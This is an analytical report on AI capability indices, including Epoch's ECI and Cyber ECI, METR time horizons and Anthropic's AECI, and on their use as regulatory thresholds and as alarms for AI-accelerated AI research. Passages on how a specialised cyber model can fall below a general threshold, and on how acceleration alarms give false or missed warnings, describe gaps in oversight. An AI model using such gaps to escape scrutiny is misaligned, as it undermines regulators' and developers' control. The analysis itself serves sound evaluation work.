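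Cybersecurity needed a different procedure because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. To create the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general data, fitted everything together with the older method, and estimated each model's capability from the cyber scores. Because the Cyber ECI comes from a separate fit, it can lag behind updates to the general index.

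### Claude Mythos Preview

The most important result for policy comes from an early version of the Cyber ECI. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous in cybersecurity for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

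Some people had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI gives two reasons for this. Some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. Newer and harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a clear gap between the two models.

The exact size of the lead depends on how Epoch built the index. Epoch used about fifteen benchmarks, but counted the four difficulty levels of one British government benchmark separately, which gives that benchmark more weight under the ECI's method. Epoch also had to guess the maximum possible score on ExploitGym, because many of its 898 software flaws may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires. It chose 65%, and reports that any maximum of 50% or more gives similar results.

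Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, so the seven-month figure covers only part of what a hacker does. Epoch AI found less clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at discovering flaws, a skill for which no unsaturated benchmark existed.

The general index gave no comparable warning of unusual strength in hacking. Mythos Preview doesn't appear in Epoch AI's general table of September 2026. GPT-5.5 does, with an ECI of 158.7, while the trend for frontier models stood at 160.1 on its release date. That put it about five weeks behind the general trend, although it was about three months ahead on the Cyber ECI. The uncertainty range for its general score includes the trend, so it may not have been behind.

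### How a general threshold could miss a specialised model

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, because the index is meant to capture a broad ability rather than particular skills. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

Suppose a rule applies to models with an ECI of at least 162. A new model performs at the level of a 158 model on 19 benchmarks and at the level of a 170 model on one cyber benchmark. If all twenty are equally informative, its ECI is about

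(19 × 158 + 170) / 20 = 158.6

The rule doesn't apply to the model, even though the model is well above 162 in cyber, the field that might worry a regulator. Its cyber level would have to be 238 to raise its ECI to 162. In practice even that wouldn't be enough, because the model would score close to 100% on the cyber benchmark long before reaching that level, and near-perfect scores have little influence on the ECI.

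Lowering the threshold to 158 would catch this model, but also every ordinary model that scores 158. The further ahead a specialised model can get, the further a regulator would have to lower the threshold. The general index rises 14 points a year, so seven months of progress is about eight points, roughly the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.

A threshold can also miss a model that has no score. Epoch AI calculates a general ECI only for models with enough benchmark results, and says that the early version of Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general one. A developer that withholds a dangerous model from the public also withholds it from most independent testers, so the models that a rule most needs to cover may have the fewest scores.

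The counterargument is that general capability still predicts many specific skills, and very lopsided models seem to be rare at the frontier. Burnham names OpenAI's Codex series, built for programming, as one of the few prominent specialised families. Yet in Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.3 Codex had the highest general ECI of any model when it came out in February 2026, so a rule based on the general index would have covered it before any of its rivals.

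This is a good argument for using a general index to decide which models to examine more closely. It is a much weaker argument for using one to decide which models are safe, because the danger comes from the exceptions. With a correlation of 0.73 between typical benchmarks, a model can still be ordinary in most fields and far ahead in one.

### Fitting several abilities to individual questions

Researchers can also estimate several abilities at once instead of assuming there is only one. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, using individual questions instead of whole-benchmark averages. They gave each of 65 models 109,564 questions from 163 tasks and recorded whether each answer was right.

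Their equation extends the one behind the ECI:

probability of a correct answer = σ(α(*g* + *k*₁*a*₁ + *k*₂*a*₂ − *d*))

Here *g* is the model's general ability, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are two further abilities, and *d* and α are the question's difficulty and slope. *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how much the question draws on each of the further abilities. On general ability alone, a model with *g* = 1.0 has a 45% chance of correctly answering a question with *d* = 1.2 and α = 1. If the model also has *a*₁ = 0.8, and the question has *k*₁ = 0.9 and *k*₂ = 0, the chance rises to 63%.

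Krumdick and colleagues tested whether this helps to predict a model's results on tasks it hasn't tried. They fitted the equation to 55 models, gave the other 10 a small number of questions, and predicted those models' scores on 112 different tasks. A program used each model's earlier answers to try to choose the most informative next question. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the models. The average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128.

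After 16 questions, a version with only one ability did about as well overall as the version with several. It was better at predicting some tasks, such as reading comprehension, and worse at others, such as mathematics. After 128 questions, the version with several abilities had the smaller error on every task. The extra abilities therefore improve predictions, but measuring them takes a fair amount of data.

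In a separate analysis of the same data, Krumdick and colleagues found that a single factor, general ability, still explained almost 70% of the variation, and that at most three factors were larger than chance would produce. But their models ranged from very small ones to large commercial ones, and such a wide range makes any general factor look stronger.

Extra abilities found this way have no names. The computer looks for the combinations that best predict the answers, and somebody then has to work out what they mean, as Burnham's colleague did when he recognised Claude in the second component. This makes the abilities hard to use in a rule, which has to specify what it regulates. *Beyond Scores* (2026) avoids the problem by starting from a table that links each question to named abilities, but its results then depend on how well the table describes what the questions require.

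*Beyond Scores* estimated models' abilities on one mathematics benchmark and predicted their answers on another. It measured success by AUC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.77 to 0.81. Predictions within a single benchmark were only slightly better, averaging above 0.81. But all three benchmarks were about mathematics, so these results are weak evidence on whether performance in one field can predict performance in another. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) also replaces the single ability with several, and tries the harder task of predicting answers in a different type of scenario. Another extension of the ECI uses four abilities and adds human test-takers.

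None of this can yet replace the ECI at the frontier. Krumdick and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from their main analysis, although a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear loss of accuracy. Their questions are mostly short and have definite answers, and they warn that long tasks may require abilities that such questions don't measure. Some of Mythos Preview's biggest gains came on long tasks that required a model to break into a simulated computer network through many steps.

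## Relating index values to tasks and to human performance

An ECI value is meaningless by itself, as Epoch AI warns. Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting values by starting from models that people have used. GPT-5 is about 24 ECI points above GPT-4, and o1-mini, at its high reasoning setting, is about half that far above GPT-4. But they admit that this gives little idea of what tasks a model twice that far above GPT-5 could do. People's impressions of a model also depend on its speed and price, which the index ignores. Converting an ECI value into test scores, task lengths or levels of human expertise makes it more concrete, though each conversion needs its own assumptions.

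### Expected test scores

The ECI's equation gives an expected score for any benchmark in the index. Epoch AI has drawn the curves for three mathematics tests of very different difficulty: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME and the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Some of the real scores behind those curves are:

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
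| Mistral 7B | 112.0 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140.5 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

A model with an ECI of 140 should get nearly full marks on GSM8K, since GPT-4 already scored 92% with an ECI of about 126. It should score roughly 69% on OTIS Mock AIME and 7% on FrontierMath, which are the averages for the models that Epoch lists within a point of 140.

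Individual models can score far from these averages. On OTIS Mock AIME, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% at a setting with an ECI of 139, while Grok-3 mini scored 78% with an ECI of 140. The 90% bands around Epoch's curves don't cover this spread, because they show only how uncertain the average is. Specialised models can be even further from the average. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny programming model with an ECI of 84.5, scored 35% on GSM8K, while Falcon-40B scored 25% with an ECI of 104.4.

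Each test also covers only part of the scale. GSM8K is not useful above an ECI of about 126, and describing frontier models requires much harder tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses Epoch's public code to convert benchmark scores into ECI values. A score of 50% on the private questions of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier, implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. A model with an ECI of about 162, close to Claude Fable 5's, should therefore score roughly 50% on those questions.

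A statement that converts an index value into a test score has to specify the version of the test. Epoch AI now lists the original FrontierMath and its second version as separate benchmarks, among the 59 in the current fit. The conversion adds no information about a model's abilities, because the index is calculated from the same tests. A regulator who learns that an index value of 140 corresponds to 69% on a practice paper for a mathematics competition still has to work out why that score matters.

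### Task length

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* begins with an estimate of how long each task takes a human expert. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives the curve as

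chance of success = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. This is the ECI's equation with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. The time horizon is easier to understand than the ECI but covers much less, because its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

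Ho and colleagues tested whether capability predicts time horizon. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models METR had measured, and used the other 40% to check it. The R² was 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. The fitted line gives the horizon in minutes:

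horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

*C* is capability on the paper's raw scale. The horizon doubles whenever 3.69*C* rises by ln 2, or 0.693, which takes 0.188 raw units. One raw unit is about 23.8 ECI points, so a doubling takes about 4.5 points. Epoch's own rule of thumb, from the index's launch, was 5 points. On the ECI scale, the formula gives:

| ECI | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 130 | 8 minutes |
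| 140 | 38 minutes |
| 150 | 3 hours |
| 160 | 14 hours |
| 166 | 36 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6, released after the paper, allows a rough test of the formula. Its ECI of 155.6 converts to about 7 hours (this is arithmetic, not a published forecast). METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, about 1.7 times as long. The difference is equivalent to 3.3 ECI points, which is about the margin of error of a frontier model's ECI. Because the formula is exponential, even a smaller margin produces a wide range of times. Epoch AI's range for o3, 145.3 to 148.5, converts to 88 to 144 minutes.

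Some of the gap may come from changes in how METR measures time horizons. Ho and colleagues used horizons from METR's first set of tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) introduced new tasks and new testing software. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) then described the correction of a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% fall is equivalent to 1.4 ECI points.

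METR's estimates are also sensitive to small changes in task results at the top of the range. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, solving another 6% of the tasks roughly doubles a model's horizon, so moving from 7 to 12 hours takes only about another 4%. The essay also reports that Opus 4.6's horizon falls by about 25% if all its failures on short tasks are changed to successes, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

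### Checking the conversion at the frontier

METR's longest task takes a person 30 hours, and very few take more than 16, so the conversion is hard to check for newer models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* applied the conversion to a version of the index that Anthropic calculates for its own models with extra internal tests. The fit to METR's 50% horizons had an R² above 0.99, although the index values were read from a chart because Anthropic didn't publish the numbers. The paper predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon (the length at which a model succeeds four times in five) of 5.5 hours.

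METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was above 16 hours. It measured the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, well short of the prediction. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that METR had tested an early version of the model, while Anthropic's index value was for the version launched in April. The comparison therefore neither confirms nor refutes the conversion. The same article lowers the 50% prediction to 33.8 hours, apparently because Anthropic had recalculated its index with 11 tests instead of 25.

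A similar forecast in February 2026 was even less stable. It first put Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, largely because of one high score on ARC-AGI-2. After Google published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 looked easier than it had in the original fit, and GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead.

Even a perfect conversion wouldn't settle how large an improvement is. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* observes that, measured in minutes, this update was a bigger advance than everything in AI before it. By the 2025 formula, the same change corresponds to about 6 ECI points, or five months of ordinary progress. The essay argues that neither scale measures true capability in equal steps, since the ECI's steps depend on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. This is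 a serious problem for claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another, but it matters less for a threshold, which only needs models to be in the right order around one point.

A model's time horizon also depends heavily on whose completion times are used to measure task length. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its other human testers at tasks taken from METR's code, so a task that took the testers ten hours would take the engineers about one.

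### Adding people to the index

When it launched the index, Epoch AI said that it had no human baseline and no ECI value that corresponded to AGI. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tried to supply the baseline by treating groups of people as if they were models. The lab collected human scores from published studies, sorted them into levels of expertise, and fitted them together with the AI scores. The results are on a raw scale, where GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81:

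| Group | Estimated capability | Position relative to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | passed by frontier models in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | slightly above GPT-5 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | far above GPT-5 |

The newer GPT-6 Astra is 16 ECI points above GPT-5, or about 0.7 raw units if the lab's units are the same size as those in the 2025 paper. That would put it at about 3.5, above the committee of experts but well below the top performers.

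The lab got this sensible order only by leaving out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense and simple visual reasoning. With all 38 included, average people scored higher than the domain experts.

The ECI's equation shows why. Average people score 77% on ARC-AGI, which models found very hard for years. With the difficulty and slope that Epoch gives for that test, a score of 77% implies an ECI of

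145.4 + 1.21 / 0.21 ≈ 151

That is above GPT-5. Science and technology graduates score 98%, which implies an index value of about 164. But crowd workers, whom the lab also counts as average people, scored only 34.5% on MMLU, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The experts' scores came mostly from hard academic tests, so the experts had little chance to earn credit for puzzles that are easy for people but hard for models.

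The lab thinks more data would probably fix this. When it added estimated scores for the tests each group hadn't taken, most of the expert groups moved above the average person, who still ranked too high. Missing data is clearly part of the problem, but more data can't fix all of it, because the ECI's equation gives a more capable test-taker a higher expected score on every benchmark. GPT-4 should score about 2% on ARC-AGI, far below the average person, yet the lab estimates that frontier models had passed average people on technical tests before GPT-4 came out. No single pair of ECI values for GPT-4 and the average person can reproduce both results.

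Removing the eight tests resolves the conflict by discarding much of the evidence that people were ahead. The remaining scale covers technical and scientific questions with definite answers. One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable, so models can't have surpassed them in any general sense. The lab replied that it was claiming only that models match experts' accuracy on these tests. It added that a model at "domain expert" level can't necessarily replace an expert at work.

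### Four abilities instead of one

A later version of the model, fitted in August 2026, keeps the puzzle tests and gives every test-taker four abilities. The expected score takes roughly this form:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*k*₁*a*₁ + *k*₂*a*₂ + *k*₃*a*₃ + *k*₄*a*₄ − *d*)

As in Krumdick and colleagues' equation, each *k* measures how much the test draws on an ability *a*, and *d* is the difficulty. The new term, *c*, is the score from pure guessing, which is 0.25 on a four-option test. An average person can have a high *a* for puzzles and a low *a* for science, while GPT-4 has the reverse.

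The researchers named the four abilities after the tests that depend on them most:

| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, visual physics puzzles | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | probably above every human group |
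| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index (long work tasks) | about level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | below people, but untested on frontier models |

These results predate GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers doubt some of them. On the science ability, every model since 2023 has scored above every human group, which they think reflects breadth of recall more than scientific skill. PhD-level scientists outside their own field scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing. Humans appear to lead on older question-answering only because nobody had run those tests on frontier models.

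Four abilities predict scores much better than one. Using four improved a standard measure of how well a model predicts results left out of the fit by about 1,000 units, with a standard error of 33. But only 6% of the possible scores existed, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of abilities.

The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first was that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The second was that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and that a committee is at least as good as its members. The second is plausible, but the order of these groups, which the earlier version got wrong, is now partly assumed rather than estimated.

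Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. Frontier models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence in those six runs, but not in the four. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so the data couldn't show which was right.

### The quality of the human data

*Position* (2025), a review of 115 human baselines in AI evaluations, found shortcomings in how researchers produced them. The baselines in these two models illustrate such problems. In the first, most groups have only two to four scores, and the "top performer" level depends on two scores, one from the best player of a geography game and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The "domain expert" level includes two results for GPQA Diamond, 81% from one group of experts and 70% from another.

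The labels are uncertain too. In the second model, the Olympiad medallist's 90% on a mathematics test counts as a domain expert's score, and the label for a score of 89.8% on MMLU changes from "domain expert" to "high-school top performer". MMLU's creators had estimated that score from the 95th percentile of students' exam results rather than measuring it.

The AGI score avoids some of these problems because its human standard, a well-educated adult, is set before anyone grades a model. To give an index a "human level", someone has to decide which people count, which tests they should take and how to fill gaps in the data. Those decisions bring back, less visibly, the argument over definitions that an index was supposed to avoid. The human level can also move each time the index is refitted, as the scores of unchanged models do.

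Better human data would help most if the same people took both the easy and the hard tests. Burnell and colleagues' plan to test a representative sample of adults would provide such data for ordinary people, though not for experts. Even then, a model could be above human level in science and below it in puzzles, so a rule that uses "human level" would have to specify which it meant.

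## Using the speed of the index as a warning sign

A change in how fast an index rises can be a warning even when nobody can tie the index's value to a specific danger. If AI systems took over much of the research that produces better AI systems, new models might improve faster, and a capability index would climb more steeply. Watching for this requires only the slope ratio, the index's recent growth rate divided by its earlier one.

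Some changes to an index would disrupt a threshold set on its level without changing the slope ratio. If Epoch doubled every ECI score and added ten, growth of 8 points a year followed by 16 would become 16 followed by 32, and the ratio would still be 2. Correcting the estimated gap between the two anchor models would also barely change the ratio, because the correction stretches or shrinks the whole scale evenly.

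Stretching an index's scale unevenly changes the slope ratio. If a time horizon doubles every four months, the ratio is 1 when calculated from the logarithm of the horizon but well above 1 when calculated from the horizon in minutes. The ratio for the ECI therefore depends on the S-shaped curve that the index assumes between capability and benchmark score.

The ratio of recent to earlier growth depends on the choice of tests, since a new benchmark can at first inflate the newest models' scores. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year for two years and then by 20 a year for six months. If the newest model's score is 2 points too high, the recent growth rate appears to be 24 points a year, and the ratio is 2.4 instead of 2. If the faster growth had lasted two years, the same error would give a ratio of only 2.1. The ratio is therefore least reliable just after the pace changes, when a warning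 would be most useful.

### Looking for a bend in the line

Ho and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They plot capability against time for only the models that were the most capable at their release, and fit a line with one bend. They estimate the date of the bend and the slopes on either side from the data. If the later slope is more than twice the earlier one, the test gives a warning. They prefer this to watching individual benchmarks because several benchmarks can saturate in quick succession just because they were about equally hard.

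Ho and colleagues tested the alarm on simulated data with a known capability trend. Capability rose in a straight line until a chosen year and then sped up, while the benchmarks got harder at a steady rate. They gave the method only the resulting noisy benchmark scores. They varied the size of the acceleration (2×, 4× or 8×), the amount of noise (from half to four times a baseline level) and the share of models that sped up (a quarter or all).

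With baseline noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which was about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

The method also gave false alarms in simulations with no acceleration, at an average rate of 38%. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

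The probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose one period in ten contains a real doubling and the method always detects it. Then 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Even at the lowest false alarm rate, 14%, more than half of the alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. They call it ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for people who check their data repeatedly as it comes in. A regulator who ran the test after every major release would be checking repeatedly in this way, and would risk another false alarm each time.

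On real data, the method put the bend in April 2024. Capability growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 raw units a year, or from about 8.4 to 16.4 ECI points a year. The ratio was 1.95, just below the 2× needed to trigger the alarm. The acceleration was probably real, since the doubling time of METR's time horizons also fell in 2024, from about seven months to four, a speed-up of 1.75×. An alarm set at 2× will miss a true doubling about half the time if the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

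The index can accelerate for reasons other than AI systems doing research. Ho and colleagues link the faster progress after September 2024 to reasoning models, although their fitted trend steepens several months before the first of these models appeared. An alarm based on the index's speed can't show what caused an acceleration, so a rule concerned with self-improving AI would need other evidence of the cause.

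The public index has kept roughly the same pace since. The more recent estimate of about 14 points a year is 1.7 times the rate before April 2024. GPT-6 Astra gained 16 points on GPT-5 in about 13 months, or about 15 points a year. Progress in 2026 is still fast compared with 2023 but has hardly changed from 2025. A rule based on the slope ratio would therefore have to specify the earlier period used as the baseline, as well as the ratio that triggers a warning.

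### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research

Anthropic has used a slope ratio in its safety assessments since April 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that a model crosses this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

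Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, so it counts only the acceleration that comes from AI. If the threshold were based on overall pace, a company could also cross it by hiring people or buying more computing power.

Anthropic used to rule out dangerous research ability with a set of automated tasks, because a model that failed them was clearly far from the threshold. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on all of them. On one task, it made code run 399 times as fast; Anthropic considers a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Passing such tasks doesn't show that a model can replace a researcher, so the tests no longer showed whether the model had reached the threshold.

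The slope ratio was meant to help fill the gap. Anthropic argues that AI-driven acceleration can't be happening if overall capability isn't accelerating. If capability is accelerating, someone has to find out why.

A steady slope in the index is good evidence that the pace of progress hasn't doubled, but it doesn't show that AI contributes little. Research may get harder as the easy improvements run out, and help from AI could offset this, so the index would rise in a straight line even as AI did more and more of the work. By September 2026, Anthropic believed that its use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress.

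### The AECI and the jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates the slope from its own version of the ECI, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). In April 2026, the AECI covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of data, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with public ECI values. For the trend, Anthropic takes each model's best result across its settings and drops any model that didn't advance Anthropic's own frontier.

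Ho and colleagues used a computer to find where the line bends. Anthropic instead tried placing the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio of growth after the bend to growth before it ranged from 1.86× to 4.3×. The lowest ratio comes from a bend at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The highest comes from a bend at Claude Opus 4.6, where it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The lowest ratio would not set off Ho and colleagues' alarm, while the highest is more than double the alarm level.

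The highest ratio is also the most sensitive to errors in the scores, because it compares just two models released two months apart. A one-point error in either score changes the slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by almost 0.4. Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

Anthropic's error ranges may understate this uncertainty. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Any two of these subsets share at least three quarters of their benchmarks, so the refits resemble each other. A simple average recalculated this way varies only about half as much as it would across completely new sets of benchmarks. If the AECI behaves similarly, its ranges would need to be about twice as wide to reflect the full effect of the choice of benchmarks.

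In its own checks, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models and reported that the ratio was relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it comes out. This check is important because the method produces so many false alarms, but Anthropic gave no figures from it. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but by an amount that varied significantly with changes in the data and method. This was more cautious than its account of the first check. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

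### Whether AI caused the jump

Having found an acceleration, Anthropic had to explain it. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace.

Anthropic's most direct argument was that people had made the advances behind the jump. It interviewed the staff involved, who said that the models available at the time had given them no significant help. It didn't publish the details because it considers the research sensitive. Some external reviewers received more information, but everyone else has to take the claim on trust.

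Anthropic also pointed out that the slope is a backward-looking measure. If AI had helped to build Mythos Preview, that help would have come from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect on research would show up only in its successors. Anyone can check this argument, since it is a matter of logic. But for the same reason, a normal slope could not have shown that Mythos Preview was below the threshold.

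The third reason concerned productivity. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Even if the estimate is right, progress would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated the overall speed-up at less than 2×, and reaching 2× would take a productivity gain of about 40×.

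Outsiders can partly check this reasoning. Assume a simple formula in which

speed-up of progress = (productivity gain)^*e*

where *e* measures how much progress depends on researchers' output. If a gain of 40× is needed for a speed-up of 2×, *e* is about 0.19, and a gain of 4× speeds up progress by only 1.3×. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead estimated that a gain of 4× would speed up progress by about 1.75×. That implies an *e* of about 0.40, and a gain of less than 6× would then be enough to double the pace. Both estimates put Mythos Preview below the threshold, but they disagree greatly about how far below. Anthropic didn't publish the estimates behind its own figure.

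The last reason was that major discoveries credited to Mythos Preview had turned out, on inspection, to be less significant than early reports had suggested. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias, since it followed up only the positive claims and would have missed any contribution that nobody had noticed. Outsiders can't check the individual cases.

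Anthropic based the decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, not on these four reasons. The officer judged from how staff used the model that it was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

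### What later models showed

A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration look the same on the day they appear. Suppose an index normally rises by 14 points a year, and one model adds an extra 6 points, after which growth returns to normal. The slope measured from the last model before the jump, released two months earlier, would change as follows:

| Time since the last model before the jump | Slope ratio after a one-off jump | Slope ratio if the pace had doubled |
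|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 | 2 |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 2 |
| 14 months | 1.4 | 2 |

At first the one-off jump looks like the more alarming of the two. Only later models can tell them apart.

Claude Opus 4.7, released days after Mythos Preview, was on the old trend. Opus 4.8 was too. Anthropic scored it at 155.5 based on only 11 evaluations, compared with 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same set. Neither model advanced Anthropic's frontier, so neither affected the slope ratio.

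The first real test came in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, which is available to the public as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic scored it at 161.29 and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.91, a gain of 2.4 points in about two months. Growth at 67.4 points a year would have added almost 12 points in that time, growth at 28.8 would have added 5, and growth at the old rate would have added just under 3. The error ranges are too wide to exclude a gain of 5 points, but the highest ratio from April clearly did not last.

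Anthropic's reading was that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upwards without making it steeper. It kept this view for its next two frontier models:

| Model | AECI when first reported | 95% range | Benchmarks | AECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | 161.29 | 157.32 to 165.39 | 67 | 159.46 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 | 160.73 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 | 161.98 |

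The last column comes from a new fit, which lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points and Opus 5's by 1.4. Anthropic notes that these changes are well within the error ranges. But they are about as large as the differences between the models. Judging by each model's first reported score, Mythos 5.1 would seem slightly weaker than Opus 5, while the September fit puts it 1.25 points ahead.

Anthropic has not been consistent about which models count as advancing the frontier. In July, it left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because the model's score, though the highest so far, was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. But it counted Mythos 5, whose range overlaps heavily with Mythos Preview's. In September, Anthropic called Opus 5 its previous frontier. The line has so few points that each such decision can change the ratio, so a rule would have to define "frontier" in advance.

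Anthropic has also changed how it presents the result. In September it gave no new slope ratio, but compared Mythos 5.1 with a straight line fitted to the frontier before Mythos Preview. It found the model about as far above that line as other recent Mythos-class models. This is a sensible way to recognise a one-off jump, but the gap has no alarm level like Ho and colleagues' 2×, so a reader can't tell how large a gap would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

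### Catching up or speeding up

The AECI trend contains only Anthropic's models, so it can bend upwards because the company is catching up with its rivals. The public index suggests that catching up may explain part of the bend. At about 14 points a year, the trend for all developers' frontier models would have been near 157 in February 2026 and 162 in June. Claude Opus 4.6 was below that trend at 155.6, and Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on it at 162.5. This is only a hint, because Fable 5's score has a wide uncertainty range. Still, a regulator worried about the pace of AI in general would do better to use a trend that includes every developer.

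Outside readers also disagreed about how big a step Mythos Preview was. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5* described Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 on the AECI as a few points, not a generational leap. The lead was 2.8 points, or about two and a half months of growth on the public index. But neither the level nor the speed of a general index can reveal a jump in one field, and the same article called the gap in cybersecurity vast. When Anthropic asked both models to attack known flaws in the Firefox browser, with safeguards off, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

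### The weight of the slope in Anthropic's decisions

In June, Anthropic assessed its pace of progress using the AECI, internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, and the automated research tasks. By July it relied on only the first two, and in September it didn't run the tasks at all. Many of the internal measures remain unpublished, and Anthropic says they lag behind events. The AECI has therefore become the main published number supporting the finding that progress isn't accelerating dramatically.

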